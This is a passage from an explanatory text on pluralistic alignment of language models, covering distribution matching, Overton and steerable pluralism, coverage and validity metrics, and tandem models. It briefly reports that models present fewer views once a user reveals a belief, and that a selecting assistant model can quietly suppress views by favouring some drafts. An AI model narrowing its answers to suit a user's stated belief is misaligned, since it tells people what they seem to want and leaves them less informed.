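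Using the weighted average moved Mongolia from second place to tenth. As a check, Liu and colleagues compared countries' scores with how well the models answered questions about everyday life in each country. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the weighted average tracked this knowledge better than the stated percentages did. The check covered only 11 countries, and Mongolia wasn't one of them. Reporting the score for equal shares next to every result would show the problem more directly.

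### Several views in one reply

Under Overton pluralism, each reply presents the range of views, so everyone who asks about library hours gets much the same account of all three options. This preserves the range that distribution matching is meant to protect, and it lets a single persona give every reply. According to Lake and colleagues in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, post-training already pushes models in this direction.

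This approach loses information about how common each view is. A reply that gives equal space to views with 60% and 2% support creates a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving the level of support for each view. Stated percentages suit this purpose, though errors of the size Meister and colleagues found would make them rough. The approach also needs room for a long answer.

Listing more views doesn't always make a reply better, because some of them may be views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* separates coverage, the share of people's real views that a reply includes, from validity, the share of the reply's views that people really hold. If people in the town hold three views and a reply gives two of them plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1/2.

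Current assistants have low coverage. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 1,208 Americans judge eight models' replies to 60 questions. The benchmark groups people with similar opinions and counts a group as covered if its members give the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for representing their view. The models' average coverage scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that these scores had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality, so a reply that avoids taking sides may still leave most groups feeling unrepresented.

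The chosen persona has a lot of influence here, because it affects which views the model includes and how it words all of them. *POW* (2025) used indirect political tasks to map which positions various models would put forward, and found that most seemed unable to express authoritarian-left or liberal-right views. A model with that limitation will either omit such views or describe them as an outsider would.

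### A view on request

With steerable pluralism, the user picks the perspective. Somebody preparing for a debate can ask for the library staff's case against Sunday opening and get that case alone. This serves the persona target, except that the user chooses. The user doesn't get an overview of the different perspectives, and the approach helps only people who already know which ones exist.

It also depends on the model portraying the perspective accurately, which a large change in its answers doesn't prove. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers before and after the request, then subtracting the second distance from the first. A positive result means the request helped. Asking Durmus and colleagues' model to answer the question about unmarried sex as a Russian moved its figure for disapproval from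 30 points too low to 43 points too high, so the request made that answer less accurate.

The developer's persona still determines which requests the model will carry out. Sorensen and colleagues accept that some perspectives, such as hateful ones, should be unavailable, but someone has to decide which perspectives to exclude.

### One model writes and another selects

In the tandem models of Kang and colleagues, an assistant model selects one of a base model's eight drafts. This selection is used for distribution matching, and it partly protects the base model from drifting off topic. The assistant can also filter out harmful drafts or enforce a community's rules.

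The assistant writes nothing, but it can still decide whose views appear by choosing among eight drafts. Suppose the answer to a question about Sunday opening is "never" in 15% of drafts. If the assistant always prefers "never", it will choose that answer whenever at least one of the eight drafts contains it, which happens 73% of the time. If it always prefers something else, it will choose "never" only when all eight drafts contain it, about once in four million attempts. Excluding a view this way would be welcome if it came from the one malicious author in a thousand, but unfair if it came from one resident in seven. The tests covered dialogue but not opinion surveys, where an assistant may have stronger preferences among the drafts.

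Kang and colleagues are exploring a different rule for what simulated people know. If the assistant can estimate the probability that a person with a given background would know a fact, it can accept, with that probability, a draft that uses the fact. The same method could correct the shares of opinions. When opponents of Sunday opening post four times as often as everyone else, a base model drafts answers A, B and C 38%, 21% and 41% of the time. An assistant that accepted all the A and B drafts but only a quarter of the C drafts would bring the shares back to 55%, 30% and 15%. The assistant's estimates would determine the shares, while the base model would supply the residents' reasons and ways of speaking. This works only if the assistant knows the right shares and applies them regardless of its own opinion of the answers.

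### One question for three uses

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* illustrates its categories with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

A survey researcher wants to try out a questionnaire on simulated residents. Every view should appear in proportion, so 1,000 respondents should include about 200 who want no change. For this question alone, software can draw answers from the model's stated percentages. To see how views on streets relate to views on parking or taxes, the researcher needs simulated people who each answer the whole questionnaire. A base model with life stories suits this task, and perhaps a tandem model does too. An assistant's own opinion about the streets is irrelevant. The researcher should ignore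 the usual margin of error of about 3 points for 1,000 people, because it covers only random variation in the draw, and the percentages used for the draw could be wrong by much more.

**A citizen seeking advice** has to vote on the plan in a referendum. One randomly drawn opinion would not help her. The model should set out all three positions with the best reasons for each, and say plainly what is known about the effects on traffic and trade, even if many residents believe otherwise. If she wants to know what her neighbours think, it can tell her the percentages. If she mentions that she drives everywhere, the model should still present all three positions. There is a real risk that it won't, because *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. She can also ask for the strongest case for the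 side she finds least convincing.

**An agent that must act once** controls the street barriers, and the council has let it decide what to do on one Saturday. It must either close the streets or leave them open, so it can't act on every resident's view. If it sampled from the distribution, it would have a 20% chance of leaving the streets open, and nobody could predict what it would do. Sorensen and colleagues advise against such randomness where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

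A full closure is the most common answer, at 50%. But suppose those who want no change prefer exemptions to a full closure, and those who want a full closure prefer exemptions to no change. Exemptions then tie with a full closure at 50% and beat no change by 80% to 20%. The agent can break the tie by comparing the possible mistakes. Letting in a few unnecessary cars does little harm, while a full closure could leave a disabled resident unable to get home. The agent should therefore close the streets with exemptions and record its reasons, so that the council can set a different rule before the next Saturday.
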